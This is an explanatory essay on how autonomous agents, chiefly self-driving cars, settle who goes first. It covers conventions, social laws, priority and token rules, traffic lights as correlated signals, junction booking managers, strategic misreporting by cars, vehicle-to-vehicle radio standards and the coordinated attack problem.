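Two agents in equal positions cannot work out which of them should go, but people can settle this before the agents meet. *Convention* (1969), by the philosopher David Lewis, gives an example from Oberlin, Ohio, where the telephone service cut off calls after a few minutes. If both people rang back to continue talking, both heard the busy signal, and if both waited, the call did not resume. The convention in Oberlin was that whoever had made the original call rang back.

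Suppose that ringing back is expensive, so that the person who does it gains 3 from the renewed call and the other gains 6.

| | B rings back | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| **A rings back** | 0, 0 | 3, 6 |
| **A waits** | 6, 3 | 0, 0 |

Like the crossing game, this game has two pure equilibria, and each player would rather be the one who waits. In its mixed equilibrium, each player rings back with probability 1/3, so they reach each other in only 4 cases out of 9 and each gains 2 on average. Under the Oberlin rule they always reach each other, and even the one who rings back gains 3.

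Lewis calls a regularity in a recurring situation a convention if nearly everyone conforms to it, expects the others to conform, and prefers to conform as long as they do, even though another regularity would have worked as well. People must also know all this about one another. Such a convention needs no enforcement, because anyone who breaks it alone does worse. It is also arbitrary, since the town would have done just as well if the person who received the call always rang back.

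The Oberlin rule works because the first call gives the two people different roles, and both remember who called. Position gives cars at a junction different roles too. Suppose some drivers follow the rule "the car on the right goes first" and others "the car on the left goes first", and each driver is on the right in half of all encounters. Two drivers with the same rule get 0 and −1, an average of −0.5. Two drivers with different rules both go half the time and both wait the other half, an average of −51.

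| | B: right goes first | B: left goes first |
|---|---|---|
| **A: right goes first** | −0.5, −0.5 | −51, −51 |
| **A: left goes first** | −51, −51 | −0.5, −0.5 |

This has the same form as the passing game. The cars must take different actions to cross safely, but they can follow the same rule. A manufacturer can therefore install one program in every car without creating a tie, as long as the program relies on a difference between the two cars that both can see.

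### How a convention takes hold without a designer

Baek, Minnhagen and colleagues (2009), in *Flow improvement caused by agents who ignore traffic rules*, show how repeated encounters can produce such a rule. Their pedestrians play the passing game, with a payoff of 1 for a safe pass and 0 for a collision. The share of people who use a rule grows when the rule earns more than the average. If *Q* is the share who step right, it changes at the rate

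*Q*(1 − *Q*)(2*Q* − 1)

The rate is zero when *Q* is 0, ½ or 1, positive between ½ and 1, and negative between 0 and ½, so even the smallest majority grows. The same equation, multiplied by 50.5, describes the two junction rules in the table. It assumes that everybody is equally likely to meet everybody else, and it leaves out the harm done during learning. While drivers are evenly split between the two junction rules, a quarter of encounters end in a crash.

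In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) tested whether language models form conventions in this way. They used the naming game, in which two players each choose a name and succeed if the names match. Each population had 24 copies of one model. At every step, the researchers' program paired two copies at random, and each picked a letter from a list of ten, shown in random order. Both copies gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each copy could see its last five encounters, including its partners' choices, but the instructions described a two-player game and did not mention a population.

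With every model tested, the population agreed on a single letter. Populations of Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed by about the fifteenth round, and those of the older Llama 2 took longer. Populations of 200 also agreed, as did populations that chose from all 26 letters. These models are now several generations old, but the set-up doesn't require a highly capable model.

Any letter would have worked, so each should have won equally often, but some won far more often than others. Flint Ashery and colleagues traced the cause in a simpler game with two letters, Q and M. Copies of Llama 3.1 chose M 50.8% of the time in their first encounter and 48.7% in their second, neither significantly different from chance. By the third encounter the figure was 56.3%, because the copies responded differently to histories that were identical except that the letters were swapped. A copy that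 had played M and then Q, and had met the other letter both times, chose M next in 85% of cases. With the letters swapped, it chose Q in only 45%. Further encounters amplified this difference. An engineer who tested one copy without a history would have found no preference and could not have predicted which letter the group would favour.

The researchers then took populations that had already agreed on a letter and added copies that always used the other one. The share of these copies needed to make the rest switch ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter the population had adopted. Populations of Llama 3.1 switched away from the weaker letter without any of them.

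Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, question whether these conventions emerged from the encounters. They described the game to 14 models and asked whether it reminded them of any theory. Most recognised a coordination game and advised repeating a choice that had worked. The models may therefore have been reproducing research literature they had learned from. Barrie and Törnberg also object that the simulation's code narrows a player's list of names after a match, which makes it trivial that the player repeats the name.

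In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) answer that this advice suits a game with one partner. In a population, different pairs succeed with different letters at first, and if every copy then kept its letter, the group would never agree. All the models they asked described the game as being against a single opponent. A memorised ending also doesn't explain why a small minority can overturn an agreement. The reply is persuasive about the population as a whole, but recall may well explain why a single copy sticks with what has worked.

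Two practical problems matter more to a designer than the dispute. Two unbiased copies choosing from ten letters with no history match only one time in ten on average, and a mismatch that is harmless with letters can be dangerous with cars. Fleets that learn separately can also settle on different conventions, as agents from separate self-play runs can.

### Laws that a designer works out beforehand

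In *On Social Laws for Artificial Agent Societies* (1995), Yoav Shoham and Moshe Tennenholtz proposed that designers choose the rules before the agents start work. A social law shrinks every agent's permitted set by forbidding certain actions in certain situations. It has to forbid enough to prevent conflicts but still leave the agents able to act. Shoham and Tennenholtz call a law useful if every agent that obeys it can still get from any important state to any other, whatever the other agents lawfully do.

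Consider robots that carry goods around a narrow, ring-shaped corridor. If they may travel in either direction, two of them can meet head-on. A law against moving would prevent this, but the robots could then deliver nothing. If all must travel clockwise and keep moving at the same speed, no two meet head-on, and each can still reach every point on the ring. A law that makes cars on a side road yield to cars on a main road may not let every car reach its destination, because steady traffic on the main road could lawfully keep a car on the side road waiting forever.

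Finding a useful law is hard in general. *Rules of the Road* (Cai, Phan-Minh and colleagues, 2020) cites Shoham and Tennenholtz's result that the problem is NP-complete. This means a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, but nobody knows a method that finds one in every case without the running time growing extremely fast as the system grows. Trying every possible law is impractical even for a small system. If a law allows or forbids each of three actions in each of 20 situations, there are 2⁶⁰ possible laws, or about a billion billion.

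Designers therefore usually write a law for a particular setting and then prove that it works there. In a narrow enough setting, the law may need only one sentence. *A Non-Cooperative Game Approach to Autonomous Racing* (Liniger and Lygeros, 2017) models two small race cars, one slightly ahead of the other. Each can drive straight on or curve to one side. The payoffs are the distances covered in metres, or −1 if the cars collide.

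| | Follower curves | Follower goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader curves** | 0.83, 0.81 | 0.83, 0.86 |
| **Leader goes straight** | 0.88, 0.81 | −1, −1 |

There are two equilibria, and in each, one car goes straight and the other curves. If each car plays for the equilibrium it prefers, both go straight and collide. Liniger and Lygeros let the cars agree before the race to use the equilibrium with the larger payoff for the leader. This also saves computing time, because the leader can plan as if it were alone and the follower needs to check for collisions against only that one plan. The leader can safely plan this way only if the follower has a safe reply to the leader's best line. Otherwise the cars crash, so the leader must choose a line that leaves the follower room.

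### What a priority rule needs

A priority rule must cover every situation that can arise, must never create a cycle in which each agent has to yield to the next, and must depend on facts that all the agents observe alike. Rules that look sensible can fail to meet any of these requirements.

*Towards Assume-Guarantee Profiles for Autonomous Vehicles* (Phan-Minh, Cai and Murray, 2019) proposes that every car have a profile stating what it assumes about other road users and what it guarantees as long as those assumptions hold. As with any conditionally safe rules, each car's guarantees must be among the things the others assume. A car that causes an accident by breaking its guarantee is to blame.

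The guarantee is a ranking of properties, such as safety first, then avoiding deadlock, then comfort and courtesy. To compare two actions, the car counts how many properties each satisfies at the highest rank. If the counts are equal, it moves down a rank. An action that is safe, avoids deadlock and saves fuel therefore beats one that is safe, comfortable and courteous, because it does better at the second rank. Phan-Minh and colleagues prove that only this method satisfies certain consistency conditions, so two engineers who start from the same ranking must agree on which action is better.

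They suggest three guarantees for every car. It takes no action that makes a collision inevitable. It obeys traffic law unless doing so would make a collision inevitable. It may break the law to get out of a deadlock if it can do so safely.

Now suppose debris blocks one car's side of the road while another car approaches from the opposite direction. The blocked car can stay put or break the law by passing the debris on the wrong side. The oncoming car can keep its speed or accelerate. The scores below come from the two cars' rankings, with the oncoming car's score listed first. Only the order of the scores matters, not their size.

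| | Blocked car stays | Blocked car passes |
|---|---|---|
| **Oncoming car keeps its speed** | 6, 3 | 6, 6 |
| **Oncoming car accelerates** | 7, 3 | 0, 0 |

The game has two equilibria. Either the oncoming car accelerates and the blocked car stays, or the oncoming car keeps its speed and the blocked car passes. Each car knows the other's ranking, and both rank safety first, but they crash if each acts on the equilibrium it prefers. The profiles specify what each car should value but not which car goes first. Phan-Minh and colleagues suggest that the easiest remedy is communication or a convention. They also note that either car can avoid the accident by choosing its cautious action, and they leave a systematic method to future work.

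Rings can appear even when a rule gives an answer for every pair of cars. Yielding to the right creates a ring when all four arms of a crossroads are occupied, and a tolerance for small differences can create one with only three cars. Suppose a car goes first if it is more than one metre closer to the junction, and otherwise the car on the right goes first. Car A comes from the south and is 10 m away, B comes from the east at 10.8 m, and C comes from the north at 11.6 m. The junction holds one car at a time.

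- A and B are within a metre of each other, and B is on A's right, so B goes before A.
- B and C are within a metre of each other, and C is on B's right, so C goes before B.
- A is 1.6 m closer than C, so A goes before C.

All three cars wait. Each half of the rule is reasonable, and the tolerance is meant to keep small sensor errors from deciding who goes. But one car can be about as close as a second, and the second about as close as a third, when the first and third are not about as close as each other. To prevent rings of cars waiting for one another, a designer can give each car a single number and order all the cars by it. For example, the rule could round each distance to the nearest metre and break ties by registration number. The cars above would then go in the order A, B, C.

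Rounding creates a different weakness, because two cars may measure the same distance as 10.4 m and 10.6 m and round it differently. Each then has a complete order without rings, but the two orders may differ. Phan-Minh and colleagues give another example, in which two cars collide because they disagree about the facts. The cars approach a junction while the light is yellow. Car X wrongly believes the light is about to turn red and assumes car Y believes the same, so it expects both to slow down. Y correctly judges that both have time to get through and assumes X knows this, so it expects both to drive on. X slows, Y does not, and they collide, even though each chose correctly for the situation it believed they shared.

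A similar disaster occurred on 25 July 1956, when the Italian liner Andrea Doria and the Swedish liner Stockholm approached each other near Nantucket, off the coast of Massachusetts. By convention, ships that meet head-on each turn right and pass left side to left side, but this does not apply to ships that will pass clear of each other anyway. There was fog in the area, and each crew followed the other ship on radar. The officer in charge of the Stockholm judged that the Andrea Doria was slightly to his left, so he turned right to widen the gap. The captain of the Andrea Doria judged that the Stockholm was slightly to his right and would pass clear on that side, so he turned left to widen the gap. The Stockholm's bow struck the side of the Andrea Doria, and 51 people died. The owners settled out of court, so no judge ruled on whose reading was correct.

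Both men knew the convention, but they saw the situation differently, and their two sensible turns made the wrong combination in a passing game. Designers should look hardest at borderline cases like this, where a small difference in what two agents perceive changes what the rule requires of them.

### A protocol for a whole road network

In *Rules of the Road*, Cai and colleagues give a fuller set of rules for all cars to follow, with proofs of both safety and progress. The cars drive on a grid. In each time step, a car changes its speed and then drives straight, turns or changes lanes. Lanes that run side by side in the same direction form a bundle.

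If all the cars chose at the same moment, each would have to guess what the others were about to do. If they took turns in an arbitrary order, the order would have nothing to do with traffic. Cai and colleagues therefore define a quasi-simultaneous game, in which every car has a turn in every time step and the order of the turns follows from the cars' positions:

- In the same bundle, the car further ahead has precedence and chooses first.
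- Cars exactly level in neighbouring lanes have equal precedence and choose at the same time.
- Cars in different bundles have no order between them.

Each car applies these rules only to nearby cars, but the resulting priorities are consistent across the whole network. Positions on the grid are whole numbers, and a ring of cars that each had priority over the next would require a car to be ahead of itself. The rule suits driving because people already react mostly to what is in front of them. The racing rule also favours the car ahead.

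Before its turn, a car selects an intended action using a ranked profile like those in the 2019 work, now with ten properties. Safety and traffic law rank highest. The remaining conflicts arise when a car's intended action is a lane change. Two intended actions conflict if the cars would overlap, or if the one behind would have no safe way to brake. The car planning the lane change then sends a request to each conflicting car level with or behind it. Its conflict cluster consists of the cars it has sent requests to or received requests from.

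Each car carries a token count, the number of time steps since it last made progress towards its destination. The car with the most tokens in its cluster wins, and identity numbers break ties. If car 7 has waited three steps and car 12 has waited five, car 12 wins. When car 12 moves, its count returns to zero, while car 7 now has four tokens and will beat any newcomer. Identity numbers alone would also produce an order without rings, but a car with an unfavourable number might wait forever. Cai and colleagues adapted this scheme from the drinking philosophers, a generalisation of the dining philosophers in which the resources a philosopher needs can vary.

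A car may change lanes only if it wins its cluster and the manoeuvre is safe. If the other car could not make enough room even by braking fully, the first car may not change lanes and does not send a request. A car that receives a request and loses must brake.

Safety rests on the backup plan, which is to brake as hard as possible in a straight line until the car stops. Every car must always be able to carry it out without hitting anything, and no car may do anything that takes this ability away from itself or another car. The proof is an induction. If every car has a safe backup plan now, every car has at least one permitted action, namely to brake. The protocol allows only actions that avoid a collision in this step and leave every backup plan intact, so the same is true at the next step. Cai and colleagues check this separately for cars ahead, behind, level, and on other roads. They conclude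 that no two cars ever occupy the same grid point, on these assumptions:

- All cars follow the protocol, are of the same kind and move exactly as the model describes.
- Each car knows the positions and intentions of all the cars that could interfere with its next move or its braking, and it can see oncoming traffic across a junction.
- Each car knows the state of the traffic lights.
- Requests, token counts and intentions arrive without error.
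- Traffic lights govern every junction, and cars that obey them do not collide.
- At the start, each car is on its own grid point and has a safe backup plan.

The progress theorem states that every car eventually reaches its destination. Its proof works backwards from the exits. The car closest to the end of a stretch of road eventually gets away, then the car behind it can move, and so on, while the token counts ensure that every car that needs to change lanes eventually wins. This requires further assumptions:

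- Red lights last long enough for waiting cars to change lanes, but not forever.
- No fixed obstacle stands on a part of the road where cars may drive.
- Each car treats its own destination as a fixed obstacle, so it approaches slowly enough to stop there.
- No bundle has more than two lanes.
- Traffic is sparse.

The last condition severely limits the number of cars. Cars can fill a loop of streets around a block so completely that each waits for the one in front. To rule this out, the entire network must have fewer than *M* − 1 cars, where *M* is the number of grid points in the smallest loop, not counting junctions. If the smallest loop has 40 points, the theorem covers at most 38 cars, however large the city is. Cai and colleagues call the bound conservative, since it allows for the worst possible placement of cars and destinations.

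They also ran simulations on a straight road, a grid of small city blocks and a grid of large ones, with 100 runs of 250 time steps on each. Cars appeared at random at the edges and received random destinations. No cars collided, and there was no deadlock even though the number of cars exceeded the theorem's limit. By the end, 77% of the cars had arrived on the straight road, 36% on the small blocks and 43% on the large ones. The rest were not necessarily stuck, since cars that appeared shortly before the end had no time to arrive. The percentages also don't measure how long a typical car waited.

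The protocol's main achievement is settling lane changes among many cars at once, with only local information and without rings. It relies on traffic lights to settle the crossing game. Two cars on crossing roads have no order between them, so if the lights fail, the rules of precedence don't determine who goes. The protocol also doesn't settle the debris example from 2019, because it assumes that there are no obstacles on the road.

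### When one vehicle does not follow the rules

Both theorems assume that every vehicle complies, so neither holds if one doesn't, but some of the protection remains. As under RSS, a car keeps enough distance to stop behind any vehicle that brakes no harder than the model allows, whatever program that vehicle is running. A vehicle that cuts in is more dangerous because the car behind it may not have room to brake, and the protocol prevents this only by restricting the vehicle that changes lanes. The proof also relies on traffic lights to keep cars on crossing roads apart, so that part of it fails if a vehicle runs a red light.

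False messages can threaten progress or safety. A car that always claims a very high token count wins every conflict. The others brake for it and stay safe, but they may never get their turn. If a car reports a low count and then drives as though it had won, the other car will also go ahead, and the two can collide.

The protocol differs from a convention in Lewis's sense because a car that inflates its token count saves time, whereas someone who breaks the Oberlin rule alone gains nothing. Cai and colleagues prove what happens if every car obeys, but not that each car does best by obeying. To prevent cheating, somebody would have to inspect the software or make the counts hard to falsify.

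Rule-breakers do not always make traffic worse. Baek and colleagues also simulated pedestrians on a road divided into square cells. Half headed up the road and half down it, all from random starting places. When blocked, those who obeyed the traffic rule tried stepping to the right first, while those who ignored it chose a side at random. The researchers varied the share who obeyed and the density of the crowd, ran 1,000 random starts for each combination, and recorded how often the crowd jammed.

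Jams were less likely when everybody obeyed than when nobody did, but they were least likely when most but not all people obeyed. On a road 100 cells wide and 400 long, a crowd could get denser before it jammed when 60% obeyed than when 90% did. Obedient walkers going up the road drifted to one side, and those going down drifted to the other. On the way, they met in the middle and formed long, dense columns that could start a jam. Walkers who stepped aside at random broke up these columns and spread the crowd more evenly. The effect persisted under a softer rule that applied only to people on the wrong side of the road.

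The result depends on the crowd starting out thoroughly mixed, as when everybody on a busy shopping street sets off for home at once. Traffic that enters a road on the correct side is already sorted. Baek and colleagues also caution that their model captures only part of pedestrian behavior. Most importantly, it measures jams and has no collisions. A cell can hold only one person, so a walker who steps the wrong way just stops or tries the other side, whereas a driver who does the same in front of an oncoming car may hit it.

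## Settle it with a signal: lights, messages and junction managers

Cai and colleagues' protocol relies on traffic lights to settle the crossing game. When two cars are evenly matched, nothing about them determines which should go first, so a light breaks the tie by showing green to one road and red to the other. Each driver needs to see only the signal for their own road.

### Why drivers obey a traffic light

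Robert Aumann introduced the theory of such signals in *Subjectivity and Correlation in Randomized Strategies* (1974). A device picks a combination of actions at random and sends each player only their own action. If no player can gain by disobeying while the others obey, the result is a correlated equilibrium.

Suppose a light at the junction gives A green half the time and B green the other half. A has to want to obey in both cases:

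- A sees green. B therefore sees red and waits. A gets 0 by going and −2 by waiting, so it goes.
- A sees red. B therefore sees green and goes. A gets −1 by waiting and −100 by going, so it waits.

The same holds for B. Each car gets −0.5 on average and they never crash, compared with −1.98 in the mixed equilibrium. In the mixed equilibrium, each car chooses at random separately and their choices usually clash, while the light makes one random choice for both. A real light alternates, but a car that arrives at a random moment faces the same odds. No signal could do better for the pair, since one car has to wait even in the best combinations.

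The shared signal could be something other than a light, such as which car is on the right. In *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* (1987), Aumann showed that players end up in a correlated equilibrium if they start from the same prior beliefs, each maximises expected payoff given what they privately observe, and all of this is common knowledge among them. But every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium, including the lottery in which the cars nearly always wait. The theorem doesn't guarantee a good equilibrium, so someone still has to provide a signal that leads to one.

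Drivers can have reason to obey a light that is unsafe. Suppose a fault sometimes gives both roads green. By the same calculation as for the mixed equilibrium, A still does best to go on green as long as B also has green on fewer than 2 in 101 of A's greens. A driver who only maximises average payoff would therefore obey a light that causes a crash at nearly one green in fifty. Designers have to exclude double greens separately, and signal controllers commonly include a conflict monitor, a separate device that switches the junction to flashing lights if it detects a double green. Double reds are much less dangerous, and signals deliberately show red to everyone for two or three seconds between phases so that the junction can clear.

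Real drivers also disobey signals. *Safety Challenges for Autonomous Vehicles in the Absence of Connectivity* (Shetty, Yu and colleagues, 2021) reports a year of detector data from a junction in North Bethesda, Maryland. Northbound drivers ran the red light 1.91 times on average between noon and 12:15, or about once in every three signal changes. A driver who enters just after the change may assume that the cross traffic hasn't started moving, so the payoffs in the table don't describe that moment well. Lights also can't settle who goes first when they lose power, as happened in San Francisco.

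### Booking a place in the junction

Traffic lights waste a lot of time. An automated car will stop at a red light in the middle of the night even with no other vehicle for blocks. Dresner and Stone (2008), in *A Multiagent Approach to Autonomous Intersection Management*, propose replacing the light with a junction manager, a computer at the junction that takes bookings by radio. They compare this to booking a hotel room, where the guest gives an arrival time and length of stay but doesn't need to know how the hotel allocates its rooms.

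Under the simplest policy, first come, first served, a booking works as follows:

1. The approaching car sends a request with its expected arrival time and speed, its size, its acceleration and braking ability, and the direction in which it wants to leave.
2. The manager divides the junction into a grid of tiles and simulates the car's path across them.
3. If no other car has booked any of those tiles for the same moments, the manager reserves them and sends a confirmation, with any restrictions the car must observe.
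4. Otherwise it refuses, and the car slows down and asks again. No car may enter without a booking.

The manager breaks the tie in the crossing game by handling one request at a time. If two identical cars ask for the same tiles, the car whose request it handles first gets them. The cars can run the same program because Lehmann and Rabin's theorem applies only to systems without a central coordinator, and here the manager is the coordinator.

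A refused car might keep losing to others, and Dresner and Stone list the avoidance of deadlock and starvation among their design goals. A car can also hold a booking while the car in front of it in the same lane has none, so that neither can use the junction. Vasirani and Ossowski's *A Market-Inspired Approach for Intersection Management in Urban Road Traffic Networks* (2014) describes a version with a maximum booking distance. After refusing a car, the manager accepts requests only from cars within that distance until it confirms a booking.

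In simulation, bookings cut delays sharply. Dresner and Stone found that lights and stop signs can handle much less traffic than the roads that feed them, while the booking system kept delays for fully automated traffic close to the minimum. A later summary in *Legal and ethical implications of applications based on agreement technologies* (2024) adds the condition that traffic flows from the different roads are balanced.

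Another scheme without lights, simulated in *Polling-systems-based Autonomous Vehicle Coordination in Traffic Intersections with No Traffic Signals* (2016), produced delays at least a hundred times shorter than a light that gave each road equal green phases of 5, 10 or 15 seconds. A tenfold reduction would save almost as much time. If a light delays a driver by ten seconds, cutting the delay a hundredfold saves 9.9 seconds, and cutting it tenfold saves 9. The difference in capacity may matter more, because delays at the light rose steeply once more than one car arrived in each lane every two seconds, well before the crossing itself was full.

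People can't send booking requests, so Dresner and Stone added a version with ordinary lights for human drivers. A green light reserves the usual paths through the junction for anyone who might drive there, and automated cars book what is left over. When half the drivers were human, those drivers waited no longer than at an ordinary light, and automated cars waited slightly less. A more efficient version for traffic with very few human drivers gives a green light to one lane at a time. With 5% human drivers, it greatly reduced the average delay, but in light traffic the human drivers waited longer than at an ordinary light.

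### When a car with a booking breaks down

The efficiency comes from letting cars pass very close to each other. From inside a car, a planned near miss looks like an imminent collision, so the cars normally ignore other vehicles that they sense in the junction. If one car's tire bursts, the others could drive into it.

Dresner and Stone (2008), in *Mitigating Catastrophic Failure at Intersections of Autonomous Vehicles*, simulated this by making one car stop dead at a random place in a busy junction. Any car that touched it also stopped dead, and they counted the crashed cars over the next minute. They then added two safety measures. The manager stops accepting bookings as soon as a crash occurs, and it broadcasts an emergency message telling cars to stay out if they can and to start reacting to what they sense. The table gives the average number of cars involved, including the first, when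 all the traffic was automated.

| Safety measures | 3 lanes in each direction | 6 lanes in each direction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.9 | 90.9 |
| No new bookings, but no car hears the message | 2.63 | 3.23 |
| No new bookings, and 60% of cars hear it | 1.89 | 2.69 |
| No new bookings, and all cars hear it | 1.36 | 1.77 |

Most of the improvement comes from refusing new bookings, which works even if no car receives the radio message, because cars without a booking already have to stay out. The manager cannot simply cancel existing bookings. Dresner and Stone explain in a shorter version of the paper that a message can go missing, and that a self-interested car has no reason to acknowledge that it has lost its place.

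The researchers first considered making every car that received the warning brake at once. They rejected this because cars that would have cleared the junction would then stop in the middle of it, where others could hit them. A car inside the junction therefore brakes only if it detects an impending collision.

Dresner and Stone cautiously assume that today's accidents involve one car each. At 3.23 crashed cars per accident, the junction would then need about 70% fewer accidents to leave fewer cars damaged than today. They expect it to do much better, because a US government report attributed over 95% of accidents to driver error. If only the other 5% remained, the number of crashed cars would fall by more than 80%.

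That figure depends heavily on what counts as driver error. Shetty and colleagues point out that a similar, widely quoted figure of 94% includes false assumptions about what others will do. They cite an estimate that overt errors, such as drunk driving or breaking traffic rules, cause only about half of crashes. If accidents fell by only half, 3.23 cars per accident would mean about 60% more crashed cars than today, while 1.77 would mean about 11% fewer. The true result should be better, since a manager that assigns every path removes many occasions for false assumptions. But the simulation also favored the manager, which learned of each crash immediately and was tested against only one fault, a car that stopped dead.

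### Cars that misreport

A junction manager relies on what the cars report to it. *Reliable Intersection Control in Non-cooperative Environments* (Sayin, Lin and colleagues, 2018) studies two cars that report whatever serves them best. Each car has an earliest possible passing time and a desired one, and its penalty grows disproportionately the further it passes from the desired time, whether early or late. The car that reports the earlier time goes first, at that time, and a coin toss settles ties. The other car goes at its own reported time or once the first has cleared the junction, whichever is later.

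Suppose both cars want to pass at second 10 and each takes 4 seconds to cross. If both report the truth, one passes at 10 and the other just after 14. But a car that reports 9.9 is certain to go first and passes only slightly early, so the other has reason to report 9.8, and so on. If both can arrive by second 8, the undercutting stops there, because passing before 8 would be worse than waiting until about 12. In the only pure equilibrium, both report 8, and each passes about 2 seconds from its desired time.

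The lies do some good here. Two deviations of 2 seconds are better than one of 4, since large deviations are disproportionately harmful, and the manager could not have arranged this from truthful reports because it never assigns a car an earlier time than it requests. Problems arise when one car can arrive earlier than the other. Suppose A can arrive by second 6 but B not before 9.5. B can then report 8.1, a time it cannot meet, to make A pass at 8. But there are many equilibria, one for each time A might pass from 8 to just before 9.5. A prefers the later times and B the earlier ones, so the cars now have a second coordination problem in addition to the original one.

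Sayin and colleagues propose that cars report both their desired and earliest times to a mechanism that calculates any bluffs for them. It works out the equilibria, chooses the one with the lowest total cost, and submits the corresponding times to the manager. They call the mechanism strategy-proof, meaning that no car gains by lying to it, and derive this from the revelation principle, a theorem about replacing strategic play with truthful reports.

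The derivation seems incomplete. In the example, the best equilibrium for the pair has A going at 8. If A falsely claims that it cannot arrive before 9.4, the only equilibrium for the reported times has A going at 9.4, much closer to the 10 it wants. So A can apparently still gain by lying about its earliest possible time, even if lying about its desired time no longer helps. The manager would have to check A's claim, for instance by measuring its distance and speed. The analysis also covers only two cars and assumes that regulation makes them use the junction at exactly their assigned times.

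Payments are another way to make honesty worthwhile. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Suppose going first is worth 30 cents to A and 10 cents to B. If both bid honestly, A goes first and pays 10 cents. A higher bid wouldn't change what A pays, and B could win only by paying 30 cents for something worth 10. This would stop cars from gaining by exaggerating their urgency, at least in a single encounter between two cars. Vasirani and Ossowski use an auction to allocate space at junctions. Sayin and colleagues object that such auctions need a payment system and fairly complex calculations. Auctions also let wealthier drivers buy their way through.

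Human drivers do not submit bids, so GamePlan, a system by Rohan Chandra and Dinesh Manocha, infers them from how each vehicle moves. It estimates how aggressive or impatient each driver is and lets the more aggressive drivers go first, according to the University of Maryland's *Algorithm helps autonomous vehicles navigate common tricky traffic situations* (2021). The university reports up to 30% fewer collisions and deadlocks at four-way junctions than with earlier methods. This makes sense in a single encounter, because it is best to wait for a driver who will go anyway. Over many encounters, however, it rewards aggression, and drivers who notice that automated cars give way to aggressive driving may become more aggressive.

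### What a car cannot see for itself

Cars can also get information about each other directly by radio. Shetty and colleagues argue that without radio, some collisions can't be ruled out, however good a car's sensors are. Their main example is an automated car waiting to turn left across oncoming traffic. A queue of cars facing it, also waiting to turn left, hides the lane beyond. When the automated car starts to turn, a driver going straight ahead in the hidden lane may be only 12 metres from the point where their paths cross.

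If that driver takes *ρ* seconds to react and then brakes at 4 m/s², the driver can stop in time only if the speed *v* satisfies

*v*² ≤ 2 × 4 × (12 − *vρ*)

With a quick reaction of 0.7 seconds, the highest safe speed is about 7.4 m/s, or 27 km/h. Most drivers who have the right of way go faster than that. The automated car could instead watch the traffic until it had enough evidence that few cars were using the hidden lane. Shetty and colleagues calculated that, to match the crash rate of the San Francisco junction with the most collisions of this type, the car would have to see no oncoming car for 443 seconds, or several cycles of the traffic light.

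Merging onto a motorway raises a similar difficulty, but here the car doesn't know what the other drivers intend. On a busy stretch of US Highway 101, the gaps between vehicles averaged 27 to 43 metres, depending on the time of the morning. A merging car would need 76 to 94 metres to be safe if the car in front braked to a stop while the car behind accelerated, and 41 to 52 metres if only the car in front braked. Shetty and colleagues read RSS as planning for the worst case, and conclude that this would make ordinary manoeuvres impossible. But RSS requires a car to allow only for reasonable behaviour, so their conclusion depends on what counts as reasonable. The left turn is the stronger example, because an oncoming driver who continues straight at a normal speed is doing nothing unusual.

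A roadside sensor 56 metres before the crossing point would remove the problem at the left turn. It could warn a driver travelling at 30 mph early enough to stop, even with a slow reaction of 2.5 seconds, and it would also detect cars that have no radio. Messages between vehicles help only if both are equipped, but they can convey an intention, such as "I will let you in", which a sensor cannot detect. *An Unmanaged Intersection Protocol and Improved Intersection Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* describes a system in which cars manage a junction among themselves and keep many of the benefits of bookings at low to moderate traffic levels.

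Deployment has been slow. In 2017 NHTSA proposed requiring vehicle-to-vehicle radio in new cars, but it withdrew the proposal in 2023. In November 2024, the US communications regulator, the FCC, adopted final rules that reserve 30 MHz of spectrum for C-V2X, a system derived from mobile-phone networks, and phase out an older one derived from Wi-Fi. In a plan from the same year, the US Department of Transportation aims to equip 20% of the national highway system by 2028. In Europe, Volkswagen has fitted the Wi-Fi type to some models since 2019. The two types are incompatible, so manufacturers face their own version of the passing game, since either standard would work if they all chose it.

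Standards also define what the messages contain. SAE J2735, from the engineering association SAE International, defines messages for a vehicle's position and speed, the state of a traffic light, and a warning that somebody is about to run a red light. These messages describe the situation, but they don't settle who should go. SAE J3186, published in 2023, covers how vehicles propose and agree on manoeuvres. Since cars stay on the road for many years, a designer in 2026 should still expect most vehicles that a car meets to send no messages.

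### Agreement over a channel that loses messages

Even two well-equipped cars can't be sure that their messages arrive. Computer scientists illustrate the consequences with the coordinated attack problem. Two generals on opposite hills will win if they attack together and lose if either attacks alone. They can communicate only by messengers, whom the enemy may capture. The first general proposes to attack at dawn, but won't attack without knowing that the proposal arrived. The second confirms, but now needs to know that the confirmation arrived.

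More messages never solve this. Suppose some plan worked, and take the version that needs the fewest delivered messages. The sender of the last message cannot tell whether it arrived, so that general must attack either way. The other general must then attack even if the message doesn't arrive, since otherwise the first would attack alone. The plan therefore works without the last message, which contradicts the assumption that it needed the fewest. The only plans left are those in which the generals do the same thing without any messages.

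Halpern and Moses (1990) explained the result in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*. Something is common knowledge if everybody knows it, everybody knows that everybody knows it, and so on without end. A coordinated attack requires common knowledge of the plan, but each delivered message adds only one level to this chain.

In *The Electronic Mail Game* (1989), the economist Ariel Rubinstein showed that this can matter even to players who would accept a small risk. Two players each choose between a usual plan, which suits most days, and a special plan, which suits the rest. If both choose the plan that suits the day, each gains 1. A player who chooses the special plan alone loses 2, and every other outcome yields 0. Only the first player knows what kind of day it is. On a special day, her computer sends a message to the second player's computer, and the two computers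 automatically confirm each message they receive until one fails to arrive. Suppose each message has a 1% chance of failing.

A second player who receives nothing assumes that it is probably an ordinary day and chooses the usual plan. Suppose the first player's computer has sent one message and received no answer. Either her message failed or the confirmation did. Her message is slightly more likely to have failed, at 50.25%, because a confirmation can fail only if the message arrived. If her message failed, the other player will choose the usual plan. The special plan can therefore earn her at most 0.4975 × 1 − 0.5025 × 2, or about −0.51, so she also chooses the usual plan. The second player can apply the same reasoning one message later, then the first player one message after that, and so on, so neither player ever chooses the special plan, however many messages arrive.

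Rubinstein himself doubted that real people would behave this way after, say, 17 messages. It helps a car designer to know which agreements are exposed to the problem. Two cars that normally keep right face the generals' problem if they want to agree by radio to keep left just once. Both have to switch, and they collide if only one does. They should slow down or stop before they try it.

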